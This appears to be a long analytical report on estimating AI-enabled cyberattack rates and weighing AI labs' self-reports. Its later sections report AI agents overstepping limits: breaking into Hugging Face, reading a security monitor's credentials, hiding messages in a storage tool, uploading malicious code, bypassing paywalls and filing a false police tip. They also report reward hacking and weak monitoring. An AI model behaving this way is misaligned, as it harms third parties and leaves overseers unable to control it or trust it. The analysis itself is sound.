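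A database count is most useful as a lower bound. If a security chief finds eight documented cases of a failure, it has probably happened at least eight times, provided that the allegations are true and someone has removed the duplicates and composite stories. Dividing that count by the number of firms does not give a base rate, because nobody knows what share of cases passed the six filters. As in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the base rate depends heavily on how many cases stay hidden.

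The individual records are often more useful than their number because they list ways AI systems have failed. A security chief could look for cases where an agent exceeded its permissions, then test whether the company's own agents could do the same. Researchers can also use the records, as Allmendinger and colleagues did when they compared incidents with corporate filings.

A trend in the count is believable if reporting habits have stayed about the same, or if the change is too large for reporting to explain. The eightfold growth in malicious use since 2022 is more informative than the roughly 3.5-fold growth in all incidents. If increased reporting had affected every type equally, malicious use would still have become a larger share of actual incidents. But reporters may have become especially interested in deepfakes and scams, so even this comparison is uncertain.

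A company can estimate its own AI systems' failure rate better from its own records than from any public database, because it can count both the failures and the tasks those systems ran. If its logs show 3 permission violations in 60,000 agent tasks, the observed rate is 1 in 20,000. The true rate may be higher, because the logs can miss violations, and three events are too few for a precise estimate.

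## How common AI-enabled attacks are

A company can count the failures of its own AI systems, but attacks come from outside, and it may not notice them all. A security chief planning for AI-enabled attacks therefore depends on other people's figures. As of late 2026, there are good figures on how attackers get into companies but poor ones on how often they use AI to do it.

### What breach reports measure

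The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known annual study of data breaches, using cases from almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. ASIS International reports that the 2025 edition covered 12,195 confirmed breaches between November 2023 and October 2024. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 from the following twelve months.

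| Share of breaches | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers got in through a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Attackers got in with stolen login details | 22% | 13% |
| Attackers got in by phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Attack involved ransomware | 44% | 48% |
| Another company, such as a supplier, was involved | 30% | 48% |

The number of breaches in Verizon's data grew by more than 80%, but Verizon had also recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. The total depends on who contributes, so a planner cannot use it to measure how much breaches have increased.

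New contributors can also distort the shares. Suppose a data set contains 100 breaches, 20 of which began with a software flaw. If a new contributor adds 16 victims of a single campaign that exploited one flaw, the share rises from 20% to 31% (36 of 116). That matches the increase Verizon reported, although in this example attackers outside that campaign have not changed their habits.

Part of the fall in the share of breaches that began with stolen logins also comes from a change in categories. In 2026 Verizon began to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen logins at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in the comparison, so stolen logins remain a major weakness even when attackers first get in another way.

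The rise in exploited flaws is probably at least partly real, because it continues an earlier trend. The 2025 report had already recorded a 34% increase (Alger, 2025, *Verizon 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report shows rise in cyberattacks*).

To turn even an accurate share of breaches into a probability, a security chief has to multiply it by the chance of having a breach at all. In an appendix to the 2026 report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to conclude from the ransomware figure that they have a 48% chance of an attack. The figure covers only organizations that suffered a breach, noticed it and ended up in Verizon's data.

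For the manufacturer in the earlier examples, the Cyentia Institute's 9.3% can serve as a proxy for that chance. The table multiplies it by the shares for manufacturing companies in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

| Way in | Share of manufacturers' breaches | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 38% | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 13% | 1.2% |
| Stolen login details | 11% | 1.0% |

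These probabilities are rough, because the two studies define incidents differently and the 9.3% is deliberately high. But any other overall rate would give the same ranking, which is what the chief needs most when dividing up a budget. The choice of industry matters more, since software flaws (22%) and phishing (20%) were almost equally common among financial companies.

### What attackers do with AI

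Verizon's researchers at first doubted that AI made much difference to breaches. In their 2025 report, the amount of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled, but the rate of successful phishing breaches had not changed, according to CIO Dive.

For the 2026 report, Anthropic analyzed 793 users it had sanctioned for malicious hacking-related activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had sought help with about 15 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods. Most of those techniques were old. The median one already appeared in 55 known pieces of malicious software or hacking tools, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as a high or critical risk. A longer analysis by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) covers 832 accounts.

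When these users sought help getting into systems, 44% of the techniques were for phishing and 32% were for exploiting software flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in years, so attackers may be using AI heavily for phishing without succeeding at it more often. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a constant share would still mean more phishing breaches if the total number of breaches had grown.

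None of this evidence gives a rate of AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic can observe only people who use its models, and a person who asks for help with malware may never attack anyone. The breach data end in October 2025, and Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that they predate the latest frontier models.

### Why an AI-specific rate is harder

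It can be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Investigators may find a stolen password and a series of commands, but a person, a script or an AI agent could have entered those commands. Unusual speed and stray comments in the attacker's code are clues, but a careful attacker can hide both. Investigators have better evidence when an AI developer finds the attack in its own records, which only happens if the attacker used that developer's service.

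Verizon's data also leave out attempts that a firewall blocked, so they can't show whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If AI let criminals make ten times as many attempts, but each was only a fifth as likely to work, breaches would double. Someone who counted only breaches would wrongly conclude that AI had made attackers more skillful.

"AI-enabled" can also describe anything from an AI-translated email to an intrusion that an AI agent carries out alone. Suppose that, out of 100 breaches, attackers used AI for some purpose in 60, wrote attack code with it in 15, and left most of the intrusion to an agent in one. An analyst could truthfully report that 60%, 15% or 1% of breaches were AI-enabled. A firm with a 9.3% yearly chance of a breach would then have a yearly chance of an AI-enabled breach of about 1 in 18, 1 in 72 or 1 in 1,075, depending on the definition.

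News coverage can make the definition even less clear. Verizon's press release presented the 31% of breaches that began with a software flaw under the phrase "in an AI world". Reuters reported these breaches under the headline *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). Verizon had counted every exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, so a board that read only the headline would have greatly overestimated how much was known about AI's role.

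Mengesha and colleagues could not establish the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, so they labeled it "unclassifiable". Their method has four other labels, which apply only if an analyst can establish the direction of both exposure (how many people or systems are exposed to a danger) and harm per exposure. A danger is escalating if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling, and concentrating if harm per exposure is rising but exposure is falling. It is mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not, and receding if neither is rising.

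Attacks on financial companies may therefore be rising or falling even though the trend is rated "unclassifiable". As a rule of thumb, the researchers classify a trend only when the change is at least as large as the uncertainty about it. An analyst who knows the number of attacks only to within a factor of ten could not detect even a doubling. Large financial companies are among the most closely supervised businesses, so the trend for ordinary manufacturers is probably no easier to establish.

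### Two figures of 89%

Companies that survey security chiefs or sell them products publish AI-specific figures. BCG found that 89% of the companies it surveyed had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the past 12 months. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks that used AI, according to Axios. The figures match by coincidence, since one is a share of companies and the other is a growth rate.

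BCG's figure is the share of companies that reported at least one such attack, so a company that received one suspicious email could count as much as one that fought off an AI agent every week. The figure could also rise by at most 11 points, even if attacks on every company tripled next year.

More usefully, BCG's survey found that 35% of companies had suffered significant financial or operational impact from AI-enabled attacks. Even this figure seems to reflect a loose definition or an unusual sample, because the average company also reported three significant breaches of all kinds in the year, while the Cyentia Institute's 9.3% implies about one significant incident every ten years. The surveyed companies may be larger and more attractive targets than most, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that their security chiefs also counted much smaller events as "significant".

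CrowdStrike's 89% figure is a growth rate without a starting count. An increase from 100 attacks to 189 would justify a very different budget than an increase from 10,000 to 18,900, though both are 89%. The figure is based on attacks CrowdStrike observed, so it would also rise if the company gained customers or became better at recognizing the use of AI. It also includes attacks on AI infrastructure, which a manufacturer with few AI systems of its own has less reason to fear.

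*Threat Actors Embrace AI* (Security Management, 2026) reports that attackers used AI in one in four breaches in IBM's annual study, a 56% increase on the year before, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. IBM's own headline referred to one in four "malicious" breaches, which would exclude accidents and make the share of all breaches lower. Multiplying 25% by the Cyentia Institute's yearly figure of 9.3% gives a yearly chance of about 2.3%, or 1 in 43. This may be the best single figure available for AI-enabled breaches before the autumn of 2026, but it depends on whether victims can tell which tools their attackers used.

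### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 3, British officials had evidence of more software flaws. AI was helping developers find them so quickly that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

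Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the attackers were using old weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an intrusion. Security testers built these programs to probe their clients' defenses, and attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

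Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent framework, to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five other frameworks and expected the tools in use to change over time.

The NCSC gave no count, but Japan's privacy regulator counted 2,094 cases of unauthorized access to personal information that businesses reported from April 1 to October 16, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The average number of cases per day rose suddenly.

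| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1–16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

At September's rate, the regulator would have received about 160 reports in those 16 days. It received 830, which chance cannot explain if the reports were independent, but they may not have been. In December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) identified service providers as a growing route for breaches. If attackers break into one provider and 50 of its clients each report a leak, a single intrusion adds 50 reports. Heavy news coverage may also have led companies to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed.

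The count covers every kind of unauthorized access, with or without AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's figures don't count those attacks separately. The count also excludes financial and telecommunications companies, so the total number of breaches was higher.

The British evidence identifies AI but gives no numbers. Japanese reports increased fivefold, but they can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The two sources come from different countries and different kinds of agency, and a real increase in AI-enabled attacks is by far the most likely explanation for both. The fivefold figure is still a poor estimate of the size of that increase elsewhere.

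A planner can allow for this uncertainty by considering several rates. A 9.3% yearly chance becomes 17.7% if the underlying rate doubles and 38.6% if it rises fivefold. Suppose the chief gives a 50% probability to no lasting change at companies like the manufacturer, 35% to a doubling and 15% to a fivefold rise. The weighted average is about 17%. Other weights would give different averages, but the chief can record the weights now and revise them as new counts arrive. This method takes the autumn into account, unlike keeping the 9.3%, but doesn't overreact by treating the Japanese figures as proof of a permanent fivefold rise.

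### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The NCSC stressed in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. It said the frameworks gave typical attackers no new capability, but worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits its earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of attack.

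If attackers attempt familiar kinds of attack more often, familiar controls become more valuable. In an earlier example, account theft had a 10% yearly chance and would cost the manufacturer $600,000, so a login control that halved the chance saved $30,000 a year. If the rate of attack doubles, the chance of at least one theft rises to 19% and the saving to $57,000, while the control still costs $20,000. The chief can see that this purchase has become more attractive without estimating how many attackers use AI.

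The speed and thoroughness of AI agents change which security work should come first. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between two programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that relied on such weaknesses being hard to find now has more reason to list its internet-facing systems, delete old credentials and close what it does not need. A control that depends on someone reading an alert is less useful if an attack can finish over a weekend, before anyone reads it.

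The frameworks are noisy and easy to detect for now, so existing detection tools may work well against them. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. A product built to recognize today's frameworks by their noise could therefore become obsolete quickly, while two-factor authentication would still stop an attacker who has only a stolen password.

### Ranking flaws by observed exploitation

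Security teams can already rank part of their work by frequency instead of by headlines. The US agency CISA keeps a catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In February 2026 it contained 1,526 flaws, a small fraction of all published flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. These scores, updated daily for each flaw, are a kind of base rate.

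Such rankings matter because companies cannot fix every flaw at once. According to Verizon, the median organization had 16 flaws from the catalog to fix in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. Organizations fully repaired 26% of the catalog flaws that scanners found in their systems, down from 38%, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open, regardless of the year or the organization's experience.

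CISA's catalog records that attackers have exploited a flaw, but not whether they still do, so Verizon and the research firm Empirical Security examined how often attackers had used each one. They detected activity in the previous 12 months for 991 of the 1,526 flaws. Attackers used nearly half of those 991 almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days, and four-fifths of this group dated from before 2024. A team that worked only on flaws in the news would leave most of the group unfixed.

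The researchers used six years of data to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw again within the next 30 days. The probability falls by about half once a flaw has gone 30 days without exploitation, by half again at 90 days, and by half again at around nine months. After about a year, attackers are no more likely to exploit the flaw than one that nobody has ever exploited.

Giving recent events more weight is correct here because attackers who have built a tool for a flaw tend to keep using it. It was a mistake for the managers who hoarded cash after a hurricane had missed them, since hurricanes strike independently of one another. Verizon suggests that a flaw attackers are using now, even one not yet in the catalog, may deserve attention before a catalog flaw that they have not used for months.

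A sudden increase in attackers' speed could leave these rankings out of date, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has exploited it and somebody else has noticed. Suppose attackers usually start using a flaw 40 days after its disclosure and a company repairs it after 43 days, so the company is exposed for 3 days. If AI lets attackers start after one day, the company is exposed for 42 days, even though its own work has not slowed. If it waited for CISA to list the flaw before starting the repair, it would spend part of those 42 days waiting. In 2025, organizations repaired only 12% of the flaws in Verizon's data before CISA listed them, down from 17%.

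AI could also make the rankings less accurate. Old flaws become less likely to be attacked partly because attackers can maintain only a limited number of tools at once, and Verizon's researchers point out that automation could remove that limit. An agent that tries every known flaw against every target would have no reason to skip those that had gone unused for a year. A model fitted to the past six years would rank those flaws too low until its data included enough of the new attacks.

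Neither system covers a forgotten key or a badly configured account, because such weaknesses are specific to one company and are not in the public list of flaws. The NCSC says AI now finds these weaknesses, among others, in minutes. A company that fixed every flaw in the catalog could still have them, so it also needs to test its own systems.

### A model of AI misuse

When past frequencies lag, a planner can try to estimate how AI changes each cause of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, each for one type of attack, such as ransomware or disruption of infrastructure. Every model combines four inputs:

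expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each input for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They broke down the probability of success by attack step, using the MITRE ATT&CK database, which Anthropic also used. Then they estimated how each input would change with an AI system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. A simulation drew thousands of values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a range for total harm.

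In an invented example, 50 groups each attempt 4 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four inputs by 20%, the total more than doubles, to about $41 million. Someone who checked only one input might dismiss the change as small.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the total harm. No single input explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help either beginners or experts more. But the inputs are based largely on judgment. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and these simulations tended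 to predict less harm than the specialists had.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates for current AI are also out of date because they precede Mythos and the attacks of autumn 2026. The model's structure is still useful because each input can be updated separately as new evidence appears. Cheap frameworks probably increase the number of attackers and their attempts, and more thorough searches may make each attempt more likely to succeed. The NCSC reports nothing to suggest that a typical successful attack does more damage than before, so a security chief using the model could leave that input unchanged.

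## How forecasters should weigh a lab's own account

Much of the evidence about how AI changes attackers' work comes from the companies that build the AI. Only the developer can see what all its users ask for and what its models do in internal tests. The developer also decides what to publish, so both the contents of a disclosure and the lab's choice to publish it are evidence for a forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster at a bank gives a new threat a 20% chance of being severe. The forecaster thinks the lab has a 90% chance of publishing a report if the threat is severe and a 60% chance if it is not. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next table.) The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so publication raises the probability that the threat is severe from 20% to 27%.

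Suppose an outside tester would confirm the threat with probability 0.8 if it is severe and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so confirmation alone would raise the probability of a severe threat from 20% to 67%. The lab's report and the confirmation together would raise it to 75%, provided the tester did not rely on the lab's data.

This tester's confirmation is stronger evidence that the threat is severe, because the tester would rarely confirm a mild one. When a lab publishes reports on both mild and severe threats, the fact that it published a report is little evidence of severity, even if everything in the report is true.

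### Why a lab publishes

The value of a publication depends on the motive behind it. The table starts from the same 20%.

| Main motive | Chance of publishing if severe | Chance if not severe | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Marketing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Legal duty to report severe cases | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 70% |
| Getting ahead of a leak | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |

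A company that only wants to warn people has little reason to write about mild threats, but one that wants attention for its product may write about almost anything. A leak is somewhat more likely when an incident is serious, because more people know about it. A legally required report is evidence that an incident was serious only if the law sets a threshold, since a company that must report everything would report mild cases too. The AI reporting laws described earlier do not require publication, so a public post usually has some other motive.

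Companies often have several motives at once. Outsiders can only guess at the mix, but the subject of a company's report can help them guess how the report might be biased. A developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate how powerful its model is and a reason to make its own failures look small.

### What silence means

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives an economic argument for treating silence as bad news. If a seller can prove how good a product is, buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so the seller does better to reveal everything. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that this argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information to reveal.

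Dye's condition describes AI labs well. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet. Anthropic later found a fourth, which had happened in January. Its silence that spring was therefore not evidence that its tests were safe, because it had not yet done the review that found the incidents.

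The bank's forecaster can also calculate how a lab's silence should change a 20% estimate that a threat is severe. If a lab that has investigated would publish with probability 0.9 when the threat is severe and 0.6 when it is not, it would stay silent with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and its silence lowers the estimate to 6%. If there is only a 50% chance that the lab has investigated, silence lowers the estimate only to 16%. If the lab would publish severe findings less often than mild ones, say with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, silence after an investigation raises the estimate to 30%.

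A forecaster should ask whether a lab has looked for incidents before drawing any conclusion from its silence about them. If the lab says it searched a named set of records and found nothing, that is much better evidence that none occurred than if it says nothing.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had made only a few important decisions in each campaign.

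Security researchers complained that the report named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other defenders can look for in their own logs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

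Anthropic had a partial defense for the missing traces, because it said the attackers had mostly used ordinary open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces. It also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which a company writing pure advertising would probably have left out. But outsiders still could not check the 80–90% figure, which was the most striking claim.

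A lab's claim can seem better confirmed than it is once other publications repeat it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks among the year's main developments, based on security analyses by AI companies. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and their judgment that such analyses are believable has some value. But a forecaster who has already counted the companies' analyses should not count the report's summary as a second observation of the attacks.

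In autumn 2026, the NCSC provided better evidence that an AI agent could do most of the work in an attack when it described attackers using programs that direct an AI model through an intrusion. Its account made the idea much more believable but did not confirm the details of the 2025 campaign.

### The claims about Mythos

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were easier to test because outsiders could use the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported continued improvement in simple hacking puzzles and significant improvement in attacks with many steps.

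*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence two months after Anthropic's announcement. It separated the ability to find weaknesses in software from the ability to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known weakness. Anthropic had claimed the two together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Compared with the trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

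Epoch AI explains why some skeptics had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Several of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners credits to use the model, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Epoch AI could not tell how many flaws an older model would have found for the same money.

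The experience of curl, a code library that had already been heavily checked for flaws, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

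The review relied partly on Anthropic's own evidence. One of the four tests that Epoch AI credits with much of the jump was Anthropic's, and the company supplied the model's perfect score on it. But the four also included the British institute's simulated networks, which support the same conclusion. On one of these networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

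Several weeks before Epoch AI's review, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of a dramatic increase in hacking looked exaggerated. This is consistent with the review, because the index measures the model's capabilities rather than how attackers behave. Anthropic had kept the model from the public, so a quiet first month was weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had it.

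A bank's forecaster should weigh each part of the claim separately. The evidence justified expecting attackers to exploit known flaws sooner, perhaps by several months. It justified a smaller change in the estimated number of flaws AI could find, and it did not include a rate of attacks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July 2026 account had a check that Anthropic's espionage report lacked, because the victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed the break-in five days earlier. Hugging Face could have checked the account against its own logs and objected if OpenAI had misstated what happened on its servers.

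Hugging Face could not check what had happened inside OpenAI, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's August report and the reviewers it had invited. The report was specific and often embarrassing to OpenAI. Agents had used a software storage tool as a message board and had read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring system, according to Axios. On the same day, a second model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login. OpenAI also described a training run in which an agent was rewarded for copying the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate.

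People generally find a statement more believable when it hurts the person making it. A company is unlikely to invent a missed warning, so a report of one is strong evidence that it happened. The damage to the company counts as evidence of candor only if the company could have avoided it by keeping quiet. OpenAI had little choice about admitting the break-in once Hugging Face was investigating. It probably had more choice about disclosing the warnings its staff had missed in May and June, so those admissions are stronger evidence of its candor.

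OpenAI's report was good evidence of how the agents got out, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI had found every failure, because even a candid report can be incomplete.

### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic's reports on its own models show how a first account can change. In July the company described three incidents in hacking tests that had internet access only because of a configuration error. It called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

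In September Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation. It now thought Claude had been biased toward believing it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It had rerun parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

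Anthropic's count of incidents also changed. Its first search had missed a group of tests with internet access, and it found the fourth incident among them while gathering records for the research group METR. It then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as severe. An outside investigation can therefore improve a lab's account before the investigators write anything, because the lab has to search its records to prepare.

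These reports are unusual in stating how many tests the company searched, so an outsider can calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives another denominator, for a separate incident in the British AI Security Institute's own tests of Mythos 5.

| What the analyst counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the hacking tests first searched | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
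| Incidents in all records later searched | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| British test runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest, even though all three calculations are correct. The 481 million records include many that had nothing to do with hacking. In the British tests, by contrast, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model's usual safeguards were off. The institute also counted any action beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organizations, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins. All of the records come from testing and training, so none of these rates applies to a bank whose staff use Claude for ordinary work.

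Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less severe cases. It sorts them into four kinds, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic left out the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

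That decision protected the organizations but made the cases harder to check. One became checkable when the Philadelphia police came forward. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

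The police confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip, but they disagreed with the company about how serious this was. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic had not told them for months. A false tip that nobody acts on may do little damage, but detectives who receive many of them could miss a real one. A forecaster can accept a lab's description of an event without accepting its judgment of how serious the event was.

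In a blog post at the end of August, Anthropic described moving teams to security work, and those teams had to meet set criteria before they could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This disruption to its own work makes pure marketing a less likely explanation for the disclosure, although a company can also advertise its own caution.

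The table compares the four disclosures.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | Outside confirmation | Scale given | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Very little | None of the main details | About 30 targets | Admitted misuse of its product |
| Mythos, April 2026 | The model's abilities | Strong for exploits, unclear for finding flaws | Thousands of flaws | Held back a product it could have sold |
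| Hugging Face, July–August 2026 | Events on the victim's servers | The victim announced the break-in first | 41 servers | Paused work, a delayed model and a subpoena |
| Unintended actions, October 2026 | Few cases, since most organizations are unnamed | The police, for one case | Four kinds of behavior | Angry police and less internet access for its models |

The scale column contains no rates, so a planner can learn from the four disclosures what AI systems can do and how controls fail, but not how often a bank should expect an attack.

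### What METR saw

An outside reviewer who can see a lab's unpublished evidence can check whether the published part is representative. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safeguards for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

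Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR read the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make models behave. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

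The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess about the overall risk still matched Anthropic's, but they now based it more on the models' limited ability to do harm and less on monitoring. This matters to a forecaster because good monitoring might have continued to work as models improved, whereas a risk that is low because models can't yet do much harm may rise with the next model.

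The review was fairly short and relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A lab that used its veto to suppress criticism would probably have blocked this review, so the review's publication is some evidence that Anthropic was not using its veto that way.

Readers had less evidence in November. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A reader who accepts those conclusions is trusting METR's judgment and cannot repeat the assessment.

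Even so, the outside review added to the lab's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research on AI had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In several of these cases, outsiders or later evidence made Anthropic's safety look worse than its first account did. The July incidents turned out to involve more misalignment, the count rose from three to four, and the monitoring looked weaker to reviewers who had seen the withheld examples. The claim that Mythos was good at writing exploits held up much better. These cases give a forecaster some reason to expect a lab's first report of its own failure to be too mild, though a few cases from one company cannot establish a rule.

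### Whether base rates improve forecasts

Experiments support the advice to begin with a base rate. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, so it could measure what made forecasts better.

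The organizers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases. Someone who always forecasts 10% will average 0.09, while someone who always forecasts 30%, perhaps after reading a vivid story, will average 0.13. (The tournament used a version that doubles these figures.)

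*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training in probability improved accuracy in the tournament's first two years. Among other things, trainees learned to look for reference classes and to average several estimates. Working in teams also helped, as did putting the best 2% of forecasters together.

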